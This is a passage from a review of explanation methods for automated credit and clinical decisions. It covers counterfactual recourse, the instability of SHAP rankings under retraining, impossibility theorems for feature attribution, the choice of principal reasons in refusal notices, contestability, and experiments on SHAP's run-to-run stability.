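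The conflict disappears if the accepted region is convex, meaning that anyone whose data lie between those of two accepted applicants is also accepted. Each refused person then has a single nearest counterfactual, which moves gradually as their data change. The lending rule used earlier, score = 2 × income − debt ratio, has a convex accepted region. The region is not convex if the rule accepts anyone with an income of at least $40,000 or a debt ratio of at most 20 per cent. That rule accepts someone with $40,000 and a ratio of 60 per cent, and someone with $10,000 and a ratio of 20 per cent, but refuses the applicant halfway between them, with $25,000 and 40 per cent. Under this rule, the nearest counterfactual for some people is a higher income, while for others with almost the same data it is a lower debt ratio.

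Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse first and accept some jumps, which seems right. An applicant who is told to earn more is no worse off if a similar applicant is told to borrow less, provided both pieces of advice work. A counterfactual that names a target also stays valid if the applicant's data shift slightly, as long as the lender keeps the same model. Jumps are more of a problem when people read the letter as the reason for the refusal, because two almost identical applicants will conclude that the lender refused them on different grounds. One remedy in the paper is to report the whole set of directions that work, because this set can change gradually even where any single choice from it must jump.

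### Retraining when inputs are correlated

Retraining is most likely to reorder an applicant's reasons when two inputs carry much the same information, because a model can then use either one without losing accuracy. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that in such cases no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. They define these terms narrowly. A faithful ranking puts one input above another whenever the model gives the first more importance. A stable ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce. A complete ranking orders every pair of inputs, with no ties.

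The proof takes two equally good models, one that relies more on income than on debt ratio and one that relies more on debt ratio. A complete ranking has to put one of these features above the other, say income. If the ranking is stable, income also ranks higher for the second model, so the ranking is not faithful to that model. If debt ratio ranks higher instead, the ranking is not faithful to the first model.

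This argument is hard to dispute, and a computer has checked it in the proof language Lean, but it depends on the premise that both models exist. The proof does not use correlation, which is only a reason to expect the premise to hold. Caraker and colleagues show that the premise holds when two inputs are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them would change neither the statistical pattern of the data nor how the training procedure treats them. Each order then comes up in half of all training runs. Real inputs are seldom exactly interchangeable, and if one is clearly more useful than the other, their order can be stable even at a very high correlation.

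The paper also estimates how lopsided a single model can be. Boosted models fit trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Once the model has split on one of two inputs with correlation ρ, only a share 1 − ρ² of the other's variance is still new information. In a simplified account of training, the input that the model uses first ends up more important than the other by a factor of

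1 / (1 − ρ²)

At ρ = 0.8 this is 1/0.36, or about 2.8. Income could look almost three times as important as debt ratio in one model and about a third as important in the next. In practice the factor is often much smaller, because the formula assumes that the trees capture all the signal in the input they split on. At ρ = 0.9 the formula predicts 5.3, but when Caraker and colleagues counted splits in trained models, they found ratios of 2.0 for trees with a single split, 1.3 at depth three and 1.9 at depth six. They treat the formula as an order-of-magnitude guide.

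The ratio differs for other kinds of model. The trees in a random forest are trained independently, so the ratio approaches 1 as more trees are added. The lasso, a linear method that sets many weights to exactly zero, tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the others, which makes the ratio infinite. Using a simple model therefore does not prevent this kind of instability.

### The survey of 77 datasets

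To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They looked at pairs of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 in either direction. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10 per cent of the models disagreed with the majority about which input mattered more. By this measure, 52 datasets (68 per cent) were unstable, including 35 per cent of those with fewer than 20 inputs and 93 per cent of those with 20 or more.

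The 68 per cent figure is the share of datasets with at least one unstable pair of inputs, not the share of explanations that are unreliable. Both inputs in that pair may be near the bottom of the ranking and would never appear in a notice. Datasets with more inputs also have many more pairs that could cross the threshold. The paper calls 68 per cent a conservative lower bound, because a test with 20 models will often miss a pair whose true rate of disagreement is close to 10 per cent. But the opposite error is also possible. By the paper's calculation, a pair with a true rate of 5 per cent would cross the threshold about 7.5 per cent of the time, and a large dataset can have hundreds of correlated pairs. The datasets came mostly from a benchmark collection, and lenders may remove redundant inputs before they train a model.

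### Averaging over many models

Since the three properties cannot coexist, an institution has to give one up. An ordinary explanation of one model lacks stability. Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness instead. Their method is to train at least 25 models, average each input's importance across them, and report two inputs as tied when the average difference in their importance is less than 1.96 times its standard error. The ties are essential because averaging shrinks the difference between two interchangeable inputs, but each is still equally likely to rank higher.

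In simulated data with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9, averaging over 25 models cut reversals among correlated inputs from between 16 and 19 per cent to between 3 and 4 per cent. In a dataset of 1,000 German loan applications, the order of job type and telephone ownership reversed 40 per cent of the time with single models and never with averages of 25. However, 25 models are not always enough. To keep reversals below about 5 per cent, the number of models M must satisfy

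M ≥ 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the average difference in importance between the two inputs and σ is how much that difference varies from model to model. For two closely related measurements in a breast cancer dataset, the formula gives about 120 models. With 25 models their order still reversed about 30 per cent of the time. The reversals vanished at 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, so there was probably nothing left to vary.

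The averaged ranking also raises a legal difficulty, because it describes a family of models and only one model scored the applicant. Caraker and colleagues leave that model in place and suggest that a refusal notice could name income and debt ratio jointly as the main factors. This would accurately describe the training procedure, but US rules require reasons that describe the factors actually scored, and the model in use may have relied almost entirely on income. A lender could avoid the mismatch by basing its decisions on the average score of the 25 models. If the reference profile is the same for all of them, the Shapley values of the average score are the averages of the separate Shapley values, so the reasons would describe the score that led to the refusal.

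### From the whole model to one person's notice

The theorem and the survey concern importance across a whole model, typically the average size of an input's SHAP value over many records, whereas a refusal notice concerns one applicant. The logic of the proof still applies, because if two inputs rank in opposite orders under two models for this applicant, no single list can be faithful to both. But the evidence that such models exist is harder to apply to a single applicant. Swapping the roles of income and debt ratio in a model reverses their overall importance, but it need not reverse the reasons for refusing someone with an ordinary income and an extreme debt ratio.

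Caraker and colleagues argue that explanations for individuals must be at least as unstable, on average, as the overall ranking, because averaging over people removes noise. This assumes that averaging leaves the gap between two inputs unchanged, but averaging can change it. Suppose the SHAP values of income and debt ratio have sizes 3 and 1 for half of all applicants, and 1 and 3 for the other half. Both inputs average 2, so a tiny change on retraining can reverse the overall order without changing any applicant's main reason. Conversely, one input may rank clearly above the other overall even though the two are almost equal for many people.

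More direct evidence comes from a simulation in the same paper of 10,000 loan applications, with five correlated kinds of income, including salary and bonus, and three unrelated inputs. For 43 per cent of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which of 25 models was consulted. This is not an estimate for real lenders, because the simulation was designed to contain closely related inputs. The main reason most often switched between salary and bonus. A notice that gave only "income" as the reason would be the same in both cases, but the applicant would still need to know which figure to check for mistakes.

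As with retraining in general, the result matters less for contestation if the lender has kept the original model. How much it matters for an audit depends on what the auditor wants to know. Caraker and colleagues describe an audit that uses SHAP to find out whether a model relies on a proxy for race, such as a postcode, and call its conclusion a coin flip if the proxy is interchangeable with a legitimate input. That is true if the auditor wants to know what the training procedure tends to produce. An auditor who examines the model in use gets a definite finding about that model, though it may not hold after the next retraining.

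### What an attribution leaves open about the model

An attribution can mislead even when the model is fixed and the calculation is exact. An applicant who sees a large negative value for income will probably conclude that earning more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference is unreliable for a class of methods that includes SHAP.

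The methods in question are complete and linear. "Complete" here means that the attributions add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score of the reference records. (In the work on retraining, "complete" meant that a ranking has no ties.) "Linear" means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the attribution it would have received from its own function alone.

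Suppose income is a model's only input, the applicant scores 2, and the reference records score 4 on average. Completeness requires the attribution of income to be 2 − 4 = −2. This holds whether the score rises with income around the applicant's current level or falls there and recovers only at much higher incomes. The attribution measures how far the applicant's score is from the reference average and gives no information about the slope at the applicant's income.

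The theorem extends this to many inputs. For any behaviour of the model near the applicant and any value of the attribution, there is a model that has both, because someone could adjust the model far from the applicant, among the reference records, until the attribution came out as desired. Now take any rule that uses the attribution to decide whether raising an input would increase or decrease the score. Let p₁ be the chance of a correct answer that the rule can guarantee for every model whose score increases, and p₂ the same for every model whose score decreases. Then

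p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no such rule can guarantee more than a coin toss does. The same limit applies to deciding whether the model responds to an input at all, which an auditor needs to know when checking for a forbidden input. Caraker and colleagues mistakenly summarise the result as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

The theorem has two main conditions. First, some reference records must lie outside the neighbourhood of interest, which is nearly always true. Second, the set of possible models must include functions made of straight pieces joined together, as the set of neural networks of reasonable size does. The theorem does not apply if the person knows that the model is linear. If the lender has built the model so that a higher income can never lower the score, the theorem also does not apply to the direction of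 income's effect, because that direction is known in advance.

Because the guarantee has to hold for every model in the set, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested how attributions perform on average. They took a simple family of one-input models, ax^n − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. Under their assumptions about the reference data, the attribution had the wrong sign in a quarter to a half of cases. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, raised and lowered single inputs by up to a tenth of their range, and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect. SHAP did little better than chance, though LIME and the plain slope of the score sometimes did better on simple tabular data.

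A SHAP value can still be correct as a comparison with a reference group. But recourse depends on what would happen if the applicant's data changed, and a lender can test that directly by scoring the application again with different values. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such repeated querying.

### How much an explanation narrows down the possibilities

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask more broadly whether the recipient of an explanation learns anything from it about how the model treats other cases. They represent everything the recipient already knows as a set of possible models. Learning the decision rules out the models that would have decided differently, and learning the explanation rules out some more. The explanation is informative if the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions on a random sample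 of other cases than was possible before.

By this standard, common explanation methods are uninformative when the model could be almost anything, but become informative when the recipient knows the model is simple. The table includes anchors. An anchor is a rule, such as "income below $35,000 and debt ratio above 30 per cent", given with the share of matching cases that get the same decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
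|---|---|---|
| Slope of the score | any smooth function, even with a limit on the slope | the slope has a limit and can change only gradually |
| SHAP values | a decision tree of any depth | the depth of the tree has a known limit |
| Anchor | a tree of any depth, if the share is below 100% | the depth has a known limit, or the share is exactly 100% |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the depth has a known limit, or the score can change only at a limited rate and the lender reports the counterfactual's score |
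| Closest counterfactual | none of the classes in the other rows | the model is a tree of any depth or any continuous function |

The negative results share a proof idea. A sufficiently flexible model can match any finite set of predictions and still be altered in tiny regions elsewhere to produce the required explanation. The same method works for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more does not help. SHAP fails even for additive models, where it recovers each input's contribution exactly. If the contribution of income can jump without limit, knowing its value at $30,000 does not help predict its value at $30,100.

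Restrictions on the model make a counterfactual explanation more informative. A letter that reads "With an income of $40,000 you would have been approved" guarantees approval only at exactly that income, with every other input unchanged. Without further knowledge, the applicant cannot rule out a refusal at $41,000. Suppose the lender adds that an income of $40,000 would score 4.4 against a pass mark of 4, and that the score never changes by more than 2 points per $10,000 of income. The applicant then knows that any income between $38,000 and $42,000 would pass.

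If the lender instead guarantees that the counterfactual is the closest one, the applicant learns that every smaller change would fail, but not what would happen beyond $40,000. Practical search methods usually cannot give this guarantee because they look for a close point without proving that it is the closest.

An explanation that counts as informative might still be of no practical use. The proof for SHAP relies on a tree of depth K having at most 2^K end points, so that a large enough sample uses them all up. At depth 20, that takes more than a million cases. An explanation counts as uninformative if the recipient can rule nothing out with certainty, even though it might still make some models more likely than others. Günther and colleagues acknowledge both points and leave the question of how much information an explanation carries to future work.

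They also argue that an explanation must be informative in this sense to be useful in high-stakes settings. That claim is too strong for contestation, because a counterfactual can reveal a wrong figure in the applicant's file regardless of how the model treats anyone else's data.

### How often the conditions hold

The objection that these results describe only contrived worst cases is weakest against the result on recourse. A conflict requires only a model that offers people with similar profiles different ways to succeed, and Fokkema and colleagues expect to find such cases in most non-trivial models, including decision trees and neural networks. A hiring model that accepts either a degree or long experience could easily be one. Clinical risk often rises at both extremes of a measurement such as blood pressure, but that alone causes no conflict, because the advice is always to move towards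 the safe range in the middle.

The evidence on retraining is mixed, because importance rankings become unstable only when two inputs are both correlated and similarly important. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs of inputs in 32,581 loans from Lending Club, a US online lender. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age mattered much more to the models. In simulated credit data, income and debt ratio had a correlation of 0.99, yet their order reversed only 8 per cent of the time. Rankings were less stable for Taiwanese credit card customers, whose records include bills for six consecutive months, with correlations of up to 0.95. One pair of months still swapped places 16 per cent of the time after averaging over 25 models.

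Clinical data often contain several measurements of the same thing. In the breast cancer dataset, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98, and their order reversed in 48 per cent of comparisons. Part of the instability came from testing the models on different patients. When the test patients were fixed, the share of all pairs that were unstable fell from 37 to 23 per cent. The paper also reports instability in six of nine "healthcare-related" datasets, but one of the nine is about software defects and another is about whether chemicals biodegrade. None of the four papers tests a hiring model. CVs tend to contain related inputs, such as age, years of experience and time since graduation, but an employer would have to check whether these are similarly useful to its model.

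The results on what explanations reveal depend on how flexible the model could be. Neural networks meet the richness condition that Bilodeau and colleagues set. Boosted trees do not meet it exactly, because their scores change in steps, but Günther and colleagues cover trees separately. Every tree in use has some limit on its depth, so strictly speaking their negative result never applies to a lender that knows its own model. It can apply to the applicant, because the limit helps only people who know about it. US lenders need not say in a refusal notice what type of model they used, how quickly its score can change or whether more income always helps. Even an applicant refused by a simple linear scorecard, which an explanation could reveal a great deal about, may be unable to tell how much to read into the reasons.

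## Conceptual analysis: which reasons to name and which would overturn a decision

Even a lender that fully understood its model would have to choose which reasons to put in a refusal letter. Dozens of inputs may have affected the score, and the letter usually has room for about four. The choice depends on what an applicant can do, what counts as a main reason and what would prove the refusal wrong. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have analysed these questions mostly through invented examples, which can expose a flaw in a rule without showing how often the flaw matters.

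### What a short list of reasons takes for granted

Barocas and colleagues compare the principal reasons that US credit law requires lenders to give with counterfactual explanations. Principal reasons are supposed to identify what counted most heavily against the applicant, even if the applicant cannot change it. Counterfactuals usually identify the smallest or easiest change. A counterfactual could therefore list a higher income as the change needed and omit that the decision depended largely on race, which would mislead the applicant into thinking the outcome had been within their control.

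Advice of this kind assumes that a person can change one input without affecting the others. Suppose a model uses income and time in the current job, and the letter recommends $5,000 more income. An applicant who earns this by moving to a better-paid job resets their time in the job to zero and may still be rejected. An applicant who waits for a pay rise improves on both inputs, so a smaller rise would be enough. The letter mentions only income, so neither applicant learns that time in the job matters.

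The scale that determines which change is smallest usually comes from the lender's own data. One lender's data might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000, so the two lenders could give the same person different advice. Neither scale measures what that person would have to do or give up to make the change. The advice also doesn't account for how the change would affect the rest of the applicant's life. Staying in a job to qualify for a loan could mean turning down another job with better health insurance.

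Finally, the advice assumes a stable model that always rewards changes in the same direction and produces a simple yes or no. A model might score people with two to four years in a job higher than people with five or more, so an applicant trying to build up more years could overshoot. Lenders also set interest rates, so a counterfactual might lead to an expensive loan when the applicant wanted a cheap one, and the lender could pick the target rate that maximises its own profit.

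A lender could give better advice if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans, but collecting this information would invade the applicant's privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox. Letting applicants explore many alternatives themselves avoids the intrusion, but may reveal enough for someone to copy the model. At a minimum, Barocas and colleagues want lenders to disclose how they choose which reasons to give. They also suggest considering a fiduciary duty, which would oblige lenders to give explanations in the applicant's interest.

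### A joint effect that drops out of the notice

Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that avoids some of these problems because it is designed to identify responsibility, not to give advice. It groups related inputs, such as several measures of credit history, into factors and then ranks the factors by their Shapley shares of the gap to the reference profile. The bank later sought a patent for the procedure.

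Shanklin and colleagues constructed an example in which this procedure omits the most useful reasons. The score is the log-odds of default, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, so a higher score is worse. A short credit history and high utilization (using much of the available credit) add 4 to the score only when they occur together. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The last column of the table covers a variant in which either a short history or high utilization is enough to add the full 4.

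| Factor | Shapley share, in both versions | Fall in score if only this factor is corrected: penalty needs both | The same: penalty needs either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries, although correcting either of the other two factors would help more. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who scores more than 6 above the reference profile, and this applicant scores 9.5 above it. Correcting utilization alone would reduce the gap to 5.5, enough for approval, whereas correcting delinquency alone would leave it at 6.5. If the utilization figure were a clerical error, the applicant should have received the loan, but nothing in the notice would prompt them to check it.

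Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case, but it fails in the variant. There, correcting only one of the two factors leaves the penalty in place, so both score zero even though together they produce the largest penalty in the file. The Shapley shares are the same in both versions, so they do not show whether an applicant needs to correct one entry or two.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the Shapley ranking is justified only if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility for the gap. Regulation B does not require that reading, and its aim of helping applicants find errors counts against it. They do not propose a replacement rule. Treating history and utilization as a single factor, which the Wells Fargo procedure would allow, would partly solve the problem. The pair would then receive 4 and rank first in both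 versions, but the letter would still have to state whether correcting only one of them would be enough.

### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

Measuring which list is more faithful to the model may not settle such disputes, because the result can depend on the test used. Shanklin and colleagues analysed eight published tests of faithfulness and found that they check different claims. Some keep or remove the named inputs, as described earlier, and others check whether the attributions predict how the score changes when inputs change.

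To prove that the tests can conflict, they built a model with four inputs and a score of 20, and compared three attributions. The table lists each attribution's two highest-ranked inputs.

| Top two inputs | Error in predicting the effect of single changes (lower is better) | Score lost when only these inputs remain (lower is better) | Score lost without these inputs (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
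| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each test favours a different explanation, and more careful measurement would not resolve this conflict because every figure in the table is exact. Shanklin and colleagues attribute the conflict to the concept of faithfulness itself. An explanation can be accurate only with respect to some claim, and a list of inputs alone does not specify whether the claim is that these inputs were enough for the refusal or that the refusal depended on them. In their view, the purpose of the explanation must determine which claim it makes.

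Dependence seems the better reading for an applicant looking for mistakes, who needs to know whether a correction would change the result. But the either-factor variant shows that the test would have to include corrections to several entries at once.

### An error somewhere nearby

Even a well-chosen reason may not be enough to overturn a refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should lead a lender, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. They set aside objections to those standards, such as a complaint that the approval threshold is too strict.

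They distinguish four levels of contestability. At the weakest, "somewhere inaccuracy", the person can establish that the model's estimated probability is wrong for some similar case. At the next, "somewhere contestability", the model's decision is wrong for some similar case. At the third, "epistemic contestability", the decision in the person's own case differs from what their true data and the lender's threshold would warrant. At the strongest, "normative contestability", the decision is wrong because the refused borrower would have repaid. Only the last two give the lender grounds to reverse the decision.

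Freiesleben and colleagues argue that LIME, anchors and counterfactuals reach only the two weaker levels, even with sound intuitions about how credit should work. In the German credit data, they found that a model refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 marks but would have approved a loan of 1,382. A larger loan should not be easier to get, so the model must have made a mistake, but the mistake may be the approval at 1,382, in which case the refusal was correct.

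Suppose a lender requires a 50 per cent chance of repayment and an applicant's true chance is 20 per cent, so the refusal is right. But the model wrongly approves people whose true chance is just above 25 per cent. The applicant's counterfactual describes one of these people, and the applicant complains that someone almost identical would have got the loan. The applicant has found a real error, but the error is that the model would approve the other person.

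LIME provides even weaker evidence because it shows which way the model's estimates move, and these can fall where they should rise while every nearby decision remains correct. An anchor can conflict with a belief about what should be enough for approval, such as large savings, but this too shows only that there is a mistake somewhere among similar cases. The intuitions may also be wrong. For example, a lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, and very high incomes sometimes come from irregular work.

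The 38-mark example is extreme. Freiesleben and colleagues selected it because it had the closest counterfactual of any refused applicant. Their model was a decision tree that they had let grow without limit, and it was right 68 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a rule that predicted good credit for everyone. Better models may produce few such anomalies, but the logical point doesn't depend on how common they are.

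### What an explanation can still establish

Freiesleben and colleagues are criticising an idea from *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018). An explanation describes the rule a model follows, and people then use intuition to judge whether the rule is acceptable. Selbst and Barocas consider intuition powerful but limited. People can use it to recognise obviously good and bad reasons, but developers often use machine learning to find patterns that nobody would have thought of, and these may seem strange rather than right or wrong. For such cases, Selbst and Barocas recommend that developers document how they built the model, including the options they rejected. This helps a reviewer judge the model as a whole, but it may reveal little about an individual refusal.

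An explanation can be more useful when the person has specific knowledge to compare it with. In the earlier example, an applicant who already earned the $40,000 named in the counterfactual could tell that the file was wrong. That is enough for epistemic contestability, provided the other data are right and the model is sound. Freiesleben and colleagues' argument therefore applies only to explanations combined with general rules of thumb.

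Discrimination is another exception. Huang and Grote give the counterfactual "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview". A rejected applicant can use this to challenge the decision without proving that they were the best candidate, because the employer was not allowed to base the decision on race. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical grounds aside, so the two papers are compatible.

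Huang and Grote add that the applicant should be able to rely on this counterfactual even if a smaller change, such as one more year of experience, would also have led to an interview. But this counterfactual is hard to obtain, because a search for the smallest change would return the year of experience, and an employer has little reason to look further. Testing each characteristic separately may not be enough, since a model might reject a woman of colour, a white woman and a man of colour but accept a white man with the same CV. With five suspect characteristics, there are 31 combinations to test, even if each has only one alternative value.

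A person can also argue that a generally accurate model is wrong about them. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual shows that the prediction depends on his diet. The link is plausible because vegan diets often contain less iron. But this patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron, so he argues that the usual pattern does not apply to him. Such a challenge requires considerable expertise. Thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, so the hospital could reply that the prediction was right for a different reason.

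Huang and Grote think counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find plain data errors. If a bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio for a mortgage applicant, a counterfactual exposes the mistake only if it happens to mention that ratio. Showing the applicant the whole record would be simpler and more reliable. For other kinds of error, they propose letting people query the model a limited number of times, with a case worker to help them decide what to ask.

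### Whether a lender must reverse its decision

Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision: wrong data, conflicting predictions from equally good models, and neglected evidence that would overturn the decision. They support each with a theorem, but a lender is not equally obliged to act on all three.

The strongest case for overturning a decision is that it relied on wrong data. If an applicant proves that a recorded figure is false and the lender's own model approves the corrected file, the lender could defend the refusal only by arguing that its model is unreliable, which would cast doubt on its other refusals too. To make this case, the applicant needs to see the data on file and have some way to rerun the model, and a list of principal reasons provides neither. An error that doesn't affect the result should still be corrected, but it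 isn't a ground for reversal.

Conflicting models are a weaker ground. Imagine 100 equally good models that differ only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, of which 70 would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve. If approval is correct, 70 of the models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 30 are. A model drawn at random therefore has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about this applicant. In general,

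P(wrong) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

This bound can never exceed one half, so it cannot establish that a refusal is probably mistaken. It also describes a random draw, whereas the applicant faces a model that has already refused. If refusal was correct, the 30 approving models are the mistaken ones. A lender that reversed a refusal whenever some model approved the applicant would in effect loosen its approval standard. The applicant has a much stronger case if most models approve and the lender happens to use one that refuses, because the lender then has to explain why it prefers that model. In less lopsided cases, disagreement seems a good reason for a human to review the decision, which is all that Huang and Grote's lower standard of evidence requires.

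Overruling evidence is information that the model never considered. If software flags a student for cheating, the student might produce early drafts and a version history, and a teacher would be unreasonable to ignore them. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. Their theorem holds that an ideal model makes no more mistakes on average with additional information than without it.

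As stated, the theorem is correct only if the approval threshold is 50 per cent. Suppose a lender requires a 75 per cent chance of repayment and has 100 applicants with an 80 per cent chance each. It approves them all, and 20 default. New evidence shows that 50 of them have a 90 per cent chance and the other 50 a 70 per cent chance. The lender now approves only the first group, of whom 5 default, and refuses 35 people in the second group who would have repaid. Its mistakes have doubled from 20 to 40. But a 75 per cent threshold makes sense only if a default costs the lender three times as much as a lost customer, so its losses fall from 60 to 50 times the cost of a lost customer. More evidence therefore serves the lender's aims, but it does not always reduce wrong refusals.

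A real appeal also differs from the theorem because the lender has no model that includes the new evidence, so the applicant has to persuade a person that it changes the odds enough to change the decision. The theorem also assumes that the information is available for everyone, whereas applicants will tend to submit only what helps them. A lender should therefore consider such evidence, especially when its model is not very accurate, but unlike a corrected figure, the evidence does not commit the lender to a particular answer.

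Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR can be read as giving people access to all three kinds of evidence. This reading is most natural for additional evidence, because Article 22 lets people express their point of view. They accept that training several models, answering queries and reading submissions would be costly and could expose trade secrets. They reply that the right to contest means little without this information, and that a lender unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

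### When the explainer has opposing interests

This account of reversal assumes that the lender and the applicant both want the correct decision, which Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge is often untrue. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, centre their argument on this conflict of interest. A company that develops a skin cancer tool with the doctors who will use it benefits from giving them helpful explanations, whereas a bank that expects a refused customer to allege discrimination benefits from an explanation that leaves the customer nothing to challenge.

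The bank can influence which reasons it gives without lying. Post-hoc explanations have no uniquely correct answer, so it can choose the method, the reference profile and the other settings, and defend the result as technically sound. In the earlier lending example, the explanation attributed the entire gap to income with one borderline reference profile and to debt with another. A lender with error-prone utilization records could adopt the Shapley ranking, which would keep utilization off the notice in the example above. The applicant sees only one letter, so they have no way to detect the choice.

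This argument concerns lenders' incentives and opportunities and does not establish that they behave this way. Their interests also partly overlap with applicants', since a bank loses potential profit when it refuses someone who would have repaid. The overlap is smallest where the explanation could expose the bank to a lawsuit.

If lenders had to fix and disclose their explanation method in advance, they could not pick a convenient explanation for each applicant, but they could still choose the method that suited them best overall. Bordt and colleagues also doubt that outside examiners could police the explanations. An examiner with limited access can at most check that an explanation is consistent with the decision. An examiner with enough access to do more would learn more by testing the decisions directly. They conclude that a society unwilling to give companies this discretion over explanations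 would have to forbid black-box models for such decisions and require interpretable or otherwise constrained ones.

That conclusion is most persuasive for disputes about how the model weighed its inputs. An applicant who suspects a false entry can check a copy of the file, and the lender has no comparable freedom to choose what the file contains.

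## Experiments on models: whether explanations agree with one another

A lender can choose a convenient explanation only if the alternatives differ. The theorems show that they can differ, and experiments measure how often they do. If two runs of SHAP estimate the same quantity but give different main reasons, at least one is inaccurate. Different methods or models, however, can disagree without any explanation being wrong. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since several runs can share the same mistake.

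### Rerunning SHAP on the same person

Hwang and colleagues kept the model and the person fixed and ran SHAP five times, each time with a new random sample of 100 background records. SHAP's tutorials commonly use samples of this size. The model gave one applicant in the German credit data a 94 per cent chance of being a bad risk. The three main reasons were the loan amount, existing credits and the length of the loan in one run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in another. No input reached this applicant's top three in more than three of the five runs.

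That applicant was an extreme case. The median applicant in the same data had three inputs that reached the top three in at least four runs. The table shows how often the reasons changed across everyone tested when the model was a neural network called an FT-Transformer. Give Me Some Credit is a dataset from a 2011 competition to predict serious late payment, and the diabetes data contain medical measurements from 392 women.

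| Data | People tested | Main reason differs between two runs | Main reason not the same in all five runs | Top three inputs differ between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% | 49% |

A common stability check would not have detected this. Hwang and colleagues also measured the straight-line distance between the SHAP values from each pair of runs, and almost no pair exceeded the distance expected from a random model, even on Give Me Some Credit. When several SHAP values are small and close together, a slight change in each can reorder them while the distance stays small, and an applicant who receives a list of reasons sees only the order.

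Most of the 9,000 were probably borrowers whom a lender would have approved, since only 6.7 per cent of the people in Give Me Some Credit fell seriously behind on payments, so the 42.9 per cent figure is not a rate for refusal letters. The same problem affects the finding that confident predictions can have unstable reasons. Hwang and colleagues counted a prediction as confident if its probability was at least 90 per cent or at most 10 per cent, and in these data the second group must be far larger. Reasons were generally more stable for confident predictions than for borderline ones, but the reverse was true for several models on Give Me Some Credit. The German applicant with the 94 per cent risk shows that a confident refusal can have unstable reasons, though not how often this happens.

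Reasons were also unstable in a clinical dataset with many more inputs. For 84 patients tested for irregular heartbeat, with 278 inputs each, the main reason differed in 34 to 38 per cent of pairs of runs, and the top three differed in about 80 per cent. A clinician who used such a list to decide whether to trust a prediction would often see different reasons if they ran the explanation again.

### Larger samples, exact values and representative records

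Much of this variation is avoidable. When Hwang and colleagues increased the background sample from 100 records to 1,600, the share of pairs with different top-three inputs on Give Me Some Credit fell from 49 to 19 per cent. On the diabetes data, using all 313 training records as the background removed almost all the disagreement. German credit has 16 inputs, so SHAP also had to sample which sets of inputs to test, and the neural networks' top three still changed in roughly 9 to 13 per cent of pairs when the background included every training record.

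Computing time is a problem for researchers but much less of one for a lender. Explaining the predictions for 9,000 people from Give Me Some Credit with 100 background records took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per person. If the time grows in proportion to the number of background records, using 1,600 would take under three minutes per person. That seems acceptable for a letter refusing someone a loan.

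TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, can use the structure of the trees to compute exact values without sampling. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, ran it ten times on the same input and got identical values. Hwang and colleagues used general-purpose versions even for their tree models, to compare all models in the same way. Their results therefore provide little evidence about a lender that uses TreeSHAP with a fixed background.

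Making an explanation repeatable can also change what it measures. K-Means replaces the random sample with 100 representative records, each standing for a cluster of similar people. This greatly reduced the differences between runs. But for a decision tree trained on Give Me Some Credit, the top three inputs differed from those obtained with the full training data in 89 per cent of comparisons, against 6 per cent for ordinary random samples. The K-Means explanations compare each person with a different group, so they are not necessarily wrong. A lender that tested only whether its reasons stayed the same between runs would have preferred K-Means without noticing the change of group.

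### SHAP against LIME

Krishna and colleagues coined the term "disagreement problem" in 2022. According to Thackshanaramana, they found that LIME, SHAP and gradient-based methods produced substantially different attributions for the same model, and that practitioners had no reliable way to resolve the differences.

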